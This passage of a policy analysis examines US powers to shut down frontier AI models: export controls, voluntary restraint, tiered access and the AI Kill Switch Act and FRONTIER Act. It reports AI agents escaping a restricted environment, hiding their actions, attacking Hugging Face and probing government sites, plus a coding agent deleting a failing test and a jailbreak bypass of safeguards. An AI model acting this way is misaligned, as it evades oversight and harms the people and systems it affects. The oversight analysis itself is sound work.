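The controls also failed to contain the technology. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. That year President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons rules to the Commerce Department's rules. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review, and lifted most restrictions on publicly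 available source code. By then the industry had lobbied for years, and opponents of the controls had won in court in *Bernstein*.

The comparison with encryption works well for the harm to legitimate users, but it is much weaker as evidence that a shutdown is futile. The US government could not recall PGP, whereas Anthropic cut off every user's access to Fable 5 in one evening. The technologies also differ. Encryption mainly protects its users, though it can hide criminals, while a Mythos-class model can break into computers. The precedent fits open-weight models much better, since they are published files that anyone can copy. An order to stop distributing Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably do as little to stop its spread as the investigation of Zimmermann did to stop PGP's.

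### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The second precedent is closer to the June dispute, because it concerned tools for finding and exploiting flaws. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict exports of systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", and of the technology for developing it. They were mainly trying to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

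Security researchers routinely exchange the same kind of technical information. Moussouris writes that the wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks, which threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". For example, a researcher who found a serious flaw might have needed a licence to explain it to a software company in another country.

Most of the known harm, at least in the United States, was threatened rather than measured. The Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and shelved it after strong industry criticism. Other countries had gone ahead with theirs, and that year HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws, because of legal uncertainty about the controls.

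In December 2017, after the renegotiation that included Moussouris, the member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response but kept controls on intrusion tools. Commerce issued its own rules in October 2021, with a broad exception for legitimate security work. So it took four years to correct the international wording and almost eight to produce a workable American rule. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, partly because it was dealing with one company and needed no agreement from other countries.

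The Wassenaar history supports Moussouris's warning that broad rules also restrict defenders, but it shows that officials can exempt defensive work without giving up control. Such exemptions should be easier to manage with a hosted model than they were with the tools of 2013. An exporter has little control over what a buyer does with a tool, but Anthropic can check who its customers are, watch how they use the model and cut off those who misuse it.

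## Whether voluntary restraint is enough

A provider can hold back a whole model, as well as cut off individual customers, without a government order. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Several developers have since delayed a model or paused work, some on their own initiative and others at the government's request. If developers always held back dangerous models themselves, or did so whenever officials asked, the government would hardly need a power to compel them.

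### How the voluntary review works

The executive order of June 2 was the administration's main attempt to get developers to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the review, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House advisers. The agencies had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can then do three things:

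- ask, while a model is still in development, whether it counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model. The review also concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify only if it was also strong at hacking.

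The order sets out no steps for officials to take if they find something alarming. Its section on the review does not authorise them to require a licence, but the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce used ten days later. It also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If officials wanted 60 days instead of 30, a developer could refuse, but it could not use the order to stop them from imposing export controls.

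The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

### What Anthropic promised on June 30

On the day Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic made four commitments:

1. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the testers.
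2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and send them its reports on attackers before publication.
3. It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

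The second promise deals with part of what went wrong in June, when Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass and the White House heard about it from Amazon. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and it described the one in Amazon's report as minor. It set no deadline for telling officials, and it did not promise to withdraw a model if they asked.

Anthropic says the commitments partly continue nearly two years of work with government testers, so the June order cannot explain all of them. But the company made the new commitments while it needed the government's permission to sell its best model. Anthropic itself did not treat voluntary promises as enough, and in the same announcement it asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

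### OpenAI's delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

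This is the clearest case of a company accepting a restriction it did not want. The delay lasted 12 days, within the 30 the executive order allows, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework.

The review had a gap, because officials who approve a public launch learn little about what a company will do with the same model on its own computers. Within days of the approval, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test.

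### Google's delay and OpenAI's pause in training

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 but withheld it from the general public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), posted on the company's blog that day, Kavukcuoglu described the model as "rolling out soon". On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it.

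A 13-day delay is hard to distinguish from an ordinary staged launch. Google also had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. The case shows that a developer will hold a model back briefly for safety reasons, but not that it would do so for long while its rivals were selling theirs.

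OpenAI's pause was longer and probably cost it more. On September 25, the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching federal websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being told to. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

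Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, as it had in July after the attack on Hugging Face. The government websites were one reason, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also linked the pause to a separate incident on September 20, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed. A legal order to stop that model would have depended on the same kind of switch.

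OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On October 23, it announced that it had restarted internal use of its most advanced systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By then it had tightened security and cut off internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. These changes addressed the kind of failure that had caused the pause, but OpenAI set the condition for restarting and judged whether that condition was met.

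OpenAI chose to pause even though the federal government was not visibly threatening to intervene. In the same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI did face pressure from lawmakers and technology experts who wanted AI companies to slow down, and Altman had called for a slowdown too.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

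In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further research to be done by a small team working closely with the NSA.

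VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that officials were worried because Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it was "unclear if all did".

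By December 8, the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. The two companies wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

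The statement also cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. She had argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The weaknesses are mathematical facts, so anyone with a good enough model may find them. Researchers who find them early give everyone else time to change their systems.

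That is a strong argument against a long or general ban. It is weaker against a short pause meant to prevent theft, because a rival who steals a finished result does not have to discover it. Defenders also already know to adopt the new standards, and they can do so without a more detailed attack on the old ones. But cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so a pause that also covered attempts to break the new standards could leave a flaw in them for an adversary to find.

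The companies' precautions limit who can see or use the findings but would allow the research to continue. If the NSA did ask for a pause, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies agreed, refused or offered these precautions instead.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system. Officials set the standards a model must meet, help decide who gets it early and tell companies when they may release it. The think tank says these steps together amount to licensing, though none does by itself. The June order against Anthropic then serves as a warning to any developer considering refusal.

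Industry lawyers have made the same point more mildly. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the review "voluntary in form" but notes that it comes with classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed waiting period. VandeHei's report supports the think tank on the facts. It says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which the report does not name, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

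Releasing a model without permission would still be illegal under a licensing law but is legal under the present system, although Commerce could impose export controls the same day. In other ways the present system is harder on developers, because a licensing law would normally set out what applicants must show and let them appeal a refusal. Cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a developer will avoid an order either. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before launch and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

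The think tank is less convincing about motives and abuse. It calls it "certain" that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government, and may have shared some of the officials' concerns. The think tank's most alarming example, in which officials give the Republican Party early access to a model and deny it to the Democrats, is hypothetical. The think tank also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that a president can make such decisions alone and in secret, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

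Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it is faster and more flexible than a law. BGR, whose analysis comes from a former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls it "a workable starting point". The agencies designed the framework in about two months, while Commerce took almost eight years to produce workable rules on intrusion software. The NSA can also change its threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress. Officials can deal with a dangerous discovery quietly, too. The companies and the government kept the progress on encryption secret for months, which gave them time to prepare a public warning. VandeHei, despite the comparison with a secret regulator, calls this "smart, proactive thinking".

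It made sense to keep the details of the cryptographic weaknesses secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but secrecy about the rules of the review is much harder to justify. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, who decides and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing anything about a particular model. A law could also set short deadlines and let an agency update the technical threshold, so a mandatory system could keep much of the speed and flexibility of a voluntary one. It would probably take longer to start, though, because Congress would have to pass the law first.

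### Tiered access as an alternative to withdrawal

Most of these delays applied only to some users. The companies used tiered access, in which different groups of users get different versions of a model or get it at different times. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a few partners. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public but Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders. Google has a similar cybersecurity program, the Fairwind Program, and was adding hundreds of partners to it when Argon became generally available, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

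The earlier invented example of a suspension's costs can also show when tiered access is better than a full shutdown. In that example, 18 days offline cost defenders $16.2 million. Suppose that attackers can get half of the model's help elsewhere, so that a full shutdown prevents $50 million of expected harm. If vetted partners account for 60% of the model's value to defenders, letting them keep access saves $9.7 million. Tiered access is then the better choice unless more than about 19% of the preventable harm would come through those partners, for example because a spy had infiltrated one of them.

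For ordinary crime, the share would probably be far below 19%, because few criminals could pass the vetting or break into a partner's systems. It could be much higher for espionage, since a foreign intelligence service has strong reason to target the organisations on the list. Vetting has failed before. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April, and officials suspected one of Anthropic's approved partners of ties to China. If officials know which partner is leaking access, they can remove it and leave the others alone, but a full suspension is easier to defend if they know only that someone on the list is responsible.

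Tiers also create a privileged group, which large companies with government contacts are more likely to join than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. Under the executive order, officials help choose the partners, so the worry about favouritism applies to who gets access as well as to whether a model is released. When Commerce let Mythos 5 return in June, US institutions got access first and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

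Restricting who can use a model does not help when the danger comes from how the model behaves inside the laboratory. In September, OpenAI had to halt training and its own staff's use of its most advanced systems.

### Whether companies stopped when asked

| Case in 2026 | Who wanted the restraint | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Gave it only to selected organisations | Two months until Fable 5, a public model of the same class |
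| Fable 5, June 12 | Officials, by phone | Kept it online until the order arrived | 18 days, under the order |
| GPT-5.6, June | Officials | Released it to a small group first | 12 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google, as far as is publicly known | Withheld it from the general public | 13 days |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September | OpenAI, amid public criticism | Paused it | About four weeks |
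| Cryptography research, late 2026 | The NSA, according to press reports it disputes | Restricted the findings; any pause is unconfirmed | Unknown |

The two clear requests had different results. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and at that point the government had never used export controls to take a public AI model offline. Two weeks after the government first did so, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The threat of an order may explain the difference, but officials also asked less of OpenAI, since postponing a launch is much easier than withdrawing a model that customers already use. The results might have been the same if Anthropic had faced the threat and OpenAI had not. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls weeks earlier, but a source close to the company denies this.

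The threat explains much less of the companies' voluntary restraint. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the June order, and OpenAI stopped training while the president was promising not to slow the industry down. Developers evidently have their own reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment.

A company that stops voluntarily can start again whenever it chooses. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards for such a release. It may have finished adequate safeguards during that week, but nobody outside the company had to agree that they were good enough.

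Voluntary restraint has therefore worked for delays of days or weeks, mostly when the company saw the danger itself or had not yet launched the model. It has not been shown to work when officials want a company to give up a successful product that the company believes is safe. Anthropic faced that request on June 12 and did not comply until it had to. If officials are right about the danger in such a case, only a power to compel will stop the model. Companies that know the power exists may agree before anyone uses it, but knowing this can also lead them to agree to requests that have little to do with safety, especially while nobody outside can see what officials ask for. The government could reduce that risk by publishing each request after a delay, with its reasons and the company's answer.

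## How proposed laws would limit a shutdown power

No US law yet gives officials a power designed to shut down AI models. On July 23, members of the House introduced two bills that would create one. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give it to the Commerce Secretary, as part of a wider system of safety reports and outside audits for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission tell a company to take a model off the market.

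Neither American bill has become law. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Rep. Lori Trahan announced a further appeal to House leaders (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, but their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress,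 when Democrats will control the House.

### The three powers compared

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has 16 pages on emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act has about two and leaves much more to the department's judgement.

| Feature | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commission |
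| Trigger | An incident that has already happened: loss of control, concealment from monitoring, resistance to a shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A breach of the Act's rules, or a systemic risk in the EU |
| Standard of proof | None stated | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding of fact | "Serious and substantiated concern" for some measures |
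| Remedies | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Full or partial limits on development, release or internal use | Repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Duration | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| Review | The department reconsiders within days; a federal appeals court can review | The department holds a hearing; courts can usually review only a final order | The company can respond first; EU courts can review |
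| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison for wilful violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Models used only inside a laboratory | Apparently not covered | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The two American bills differ most in when officials could act. Homeland Security would have to determine that an incident "has occurred", but most of the listed incidents require no harm. These include a model hiding its activity from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

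Commerce could act before any harm occurred, but only to prevent very large harm that would come about in one of three ways: the model helps someone develop or release a weapon, including a "cyber weapon", by giving assistance that is not publicly available; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger was too urgent. In that case, the Secretary would have to explain the urgency in writing and, promptly afterwards, offer the chance to fix the problem. The order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for ending the restrictions and the repair, if one was possible.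 Maldonado's proposal for the Center for Data Innovation follows much the same sequence but includes a fixed period for the repair. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum period, so officials could argue that even the 90 minutes in June that Anthropic's side describes were enough.

The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels, or make it apply only while certain safeguards were missing. Commerce could therefore bar foreign users from a model but let vetted defenders and the developer's own foreign engineers keep using it. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud company.

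A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the department would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the department would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Courts could not hear most challenges until the Secretary issued a final order, and could then overturn that order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

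The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies faster access to a court but fewer protections before then. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Nor does the bill require advance notice, reasons addressed to the company or an end date.

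The bill may also fail to cover new models. It applies to a company that offers a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, the bill would not cover a model in the year of its release, however dangerous it was. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase means a company's AI systems in general, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably both qualify. CISA could settle this by rule, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment.

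### The European power and court injunctions

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to follow the Act's rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission gained this power on August 2, 2026, too late to use it against Fable 5 in June or OpenAI's models in July. Journalists covering those two cases have not reported any use of the power since.

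The Commission would normally move more slowly than Lutnick did. It must usually give a company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in an urgent case. Before requiring a company to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act is unclear on whether a withdrawal also requires an evaluation. An order would apply to the European market, so Anthropic could obey it by cutting off only European users. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is poorly suited to dealing with an accident inside a laboratory.

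A court injunction can also stop a model without a new shutdown law, but someone has to sue and persuade a judge that the developer is probably breaking an existing law. In an emergency, a judge can act within days if the plaintiff already has good evidence, but gathering that evidence can take much longer. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face, about 18 weeks after the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit may lead to penalties or better precautions, but it came too late to stop the agents.

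### The bills applied to the June jailbreak

No court has interpreted either bill, so the answers below are based only on their wording. They assume the bills had already been law in June and July.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| June jailbreak, on Anthropic's account | Order unlawful | Order unlawful |
| June jailbreak, on the officials' stronger claim | Order probably unlawful | Order probably lawful, on June 12 |
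| July attack by OpenAI's agents | Order doubtful, and not before about July 20 | Order arguably lawful, from about July 20 |

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, even if the officials' account is accurate. A person who persuades Fable 5 to write an exploit is misusing a model that is still under control. The bill counts a model "altering" its safety restrictions without permission as a loss of control. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model does this, but in June the users got around the restrictions without the model altering them.

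The only publicly known uses of the bypass were Amazon's own tests, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Even if the bypass had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, Homeland Security would have had to wait for an incident outside a test. Commerce could still have used export controls, because the bill does not limit any other power.

The FRONTIER Act would have let Commerce act earlier if the officials' stronger claim was true. If anyone with a Fable 5 account could get Mythos's full abilities, an attacker might well cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017, by a White House estimate. The officials' case would also have been easier to make because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a present risk would qualify even if an attack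 was not close.

Lutnick could then have issued a provisional order on the afternoon of June 12, when he imposed the export controls, and it would have taken effect when Anthropic received it. Anthropic would have received a better explanation sooner, including what the danger was supposed to be and what would end the order. It could have applied that day to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer by June 26. But the shutdown would not necessarily have been shorter, because he could have kept the model offline until July 27 without a final order, 27 days longer than the export controls lasted.

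On Anthropic's account, the order would have failed, because a few minor, already known flaws and an exploit that a small model could write do not create a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar attack. The order would probably also have failed on the officials' weaker claim, that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos, unless those portions included something much more dangerous than anyone has described.

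### When other models offer the same help

The FRONTIER Act would be harder to apply if the bypass had produced seriously dangerous exploits that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would also have written. The Act covers help with a cyber weapon only if the "assistance" is "not publicly available". Anthropic could argue that the law did not apply because anyone with an account could get this help from another model.

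Commerce could answer by citing another clause, which excludes information only if people can already find it in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. On this reading, a textbook or a public database would count as an existing source, but a competitor's model would not. Congress would have had little reason to write that limit if a developer could avoid it by calling the same information "assistance".

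Anthropic could reasonably reply that Congress put the words "other than a foundation model" in one clause and left them out of the other, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. The clauses also deal with different things, since a model that helps someone plan an attack over several hours gives more than information. Neither reading is plainly wrong, so a court might have to decide whether the comparison with other models, which was Anthropic's main defence in June, matters.

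Both readings would cause problems. If competitors' models count, one careless release could make it lawful to release any later model with the same ability. Otherwise, Commerce could withdraw a model even though doing so would take nothing away from attackers. Maldonado's proposal is better because it counts only open-weight and foreign models, which US officials cannot recall. Congress could add that distinction to the FRONTIER Act in one sentence.

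### The bills applied to the July attack

OpenAI's agents fit the purpose of the AI Kill Switch Act much better than the June jailbreak does, because they pursued aims nobody had given them and some hid their actions. But Homeland Security would still have had to win three arguments before issuing an order.

The first obstacle is the bill's exclusion of structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which did not include Hugging Face's computers, but it does not define "other structured testing". The department would also have to show that the bill covers the model, since OpenAI had not offered its research prototype to anyone outside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did have outside users. Finally, OpenAI would have to meet the revenue test, which may not be possible for a model released that summer.

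The FRONTIER Act avoids these problems because it covers development and internal use and does not exclude tests from its emergency power. The attack also fits one of the bill's three routes to harm, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The size of the risk is more doubtful, since no public account puts the damage to Hugging Face anywhere near $1 billion. Commerce would have had to argue that hundreds of agents that had already broken into one company and gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI might soon do far worse. That argument would probably be enough for a preliminary determination, but it is less certain to survive a hearing.

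Commerce would not have known which company to issue an order to until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. An order could still have prevented a premature restart, for example by banning further tests until OpenAI turned on its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. To keep the order in force, Commerce would have had to show that lifting it would bring the danger back.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules might have helped more than its shutdown power. The bill treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no harm, and would require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI staff noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. If that counted as loss of control, Commerce would have heard about it around the start of June, more than a month before the break-in. A single agent on the internet would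 hardly have justified an emergency order, but Commerce would have had reason to question OpenAI about it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could not have forced OpenAI to answer questions, because the bill provides no subpoena power. The AI Kill Switch Act does provide it, but gives companies 15 days to report incidents and exempts those that occur in tests. A law that required reports within 72 hours and allowed subpoenas would have had a better chance of preventing the July attack than either bill alone.

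### Thresholds that come too late

The most obvious objection to the AI Kill Switch Act is that officials would have to wait for an incident. Its defenders can fairly reply that loss of control and concealment are warning signs, which may appear long before anybody is hurt. The bill does not really require harm first when an AI system acts on its own, but it mostly does when people misuse a model. Even then, a human attacker's successful attack might not count if the model did exactly what the attacker asked.

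Congress could let the department issue emergency orders when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The bill already uses that wording when it directs the department to consider requiring companies to be able to respond to such evidence in stages, from slowing a model down to switching it off. The change would make the emergency power more useful but also easier to abuse, so the department would need to meet a stated standard of proof, which the bill lacks.

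The FRONTIER Act's threshold covers harm that hasn't happened yet, but it can also be too high because it counts only the harm from a single incident. If criminals used one model for 100 separate attacks that each cost $20 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no attack would qualify. The sponsors might answer that an emergency power should be for catastrophes and that police and developers can deal with ordinary crime. That is reasonable if developers cut off abusive users quickly, but less reassuring if a developer refuses to act on a flaw that is helping many attackers at once.

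### Vague triggers

A low threshold makes vague wording more dangerous. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model is out of control when it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Developers often see this kind of behaviour. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out a shutdown over one deleted test, but a company would not know in advance what the department considered proportionate.

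Khan (2026), in *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, raises the same problem about a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss of control. Khan also cites, as a warning, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

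Officials can reasonably start with a broad definition and narrow it as they learn from cases, because better definitions would take time and an emergency could arise first. But the AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly instruct CISA to do this. The bill requires the agency to update only the definitions of companies and technology, although Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers.

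The FRONTIER Act replaces some of this vagueness with numbers, but an official still has to predict whether a model will contribute to a billion-dollar loss. The Act also does not define "cyber weapon". If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, but section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. Requiring the Secretary to publish them, perhaps beginning with an independent version of the draft jailbreak scale, would make this safeguard much stronger.

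### Agencies without staff or money

To use an emergency power well, the government needs staff who can tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but provides no money for the post. The same two sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls that draft the best federal framework so far, partly because agencies cannot build technical expertise in days or even months. Congress may still fund CAISI separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes an Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding.

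Khan observes that a safety review restrains developers only as far as the reviewing agency can keep up with releases. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block it. The developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models out before it finished testing them.

An understaffed agency with a shutdown power might switch models off too readily and switch them back on too slowly, because one official can sign an order but it takes many engineers to check whether the danger is real and whether the developer has fixed it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company loses its appeal if the department does not answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the government a better reason to hire staff, because a provisional order expires unless officials finish the work needed for a final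 one.

Outside auditors could help identify dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditors would know the models better than most officials. But the hiring requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and Commerce would still have to judge the warning.

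### Business continuity

The longer companies use a model, the more an order would disrupt them. Legion had built its product around Fable 5 within days, and some customers depend on older models for far more. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company that received an order would have to tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them.

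The FRONTIER Act addresses continuity of service mainly by allowing partial orders, such as one that blocks a single dangerous use and leaves the rest of the model running. But officials would not have to choose the narrowest order that would work, and neither bill gives customers a hearing or compensation. Advance notice would help customers prepare, though attackers would also learn how long they had left. A better safeguard would be for developers to keep an older model ready to take over, as Anthropic already does when it sends a blocked Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8.

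### Political misuse

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it easy to imagine an official using a shutdown power to punish a company. The FRONTIER Act would make that harder. The Secretary would have to write down the reasons for an order and send a copy to Congress within three days, and could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

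But the protection is weakest in the first weeks, when an order could ruin a product launch. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but appoints that person and may ignore the advice. The Secretary also chooses the officer who hears the company's challenge. Until an order is final, the bill lets courts consider only claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. Anthropic won in California on a different kind of claim, that officials had used their powers to retaliate against it. It would probably have to wait up to 45 days to bring such a claim against a provisional order. The public might not see a provisional order, because the Secretary would have to publish only final orders and decisions to lift an order.

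The government has a good reason for some delay in court review, because a judge who suspended an order on the first day could let a real attack go ahead. Congress could address this risk by keeping the order in force during a lawsuit but requiring a court to rule within, say, ten days. Judges could also examine secret evidence in private, so national security does not require that officials alone decide whether their own order is justified.

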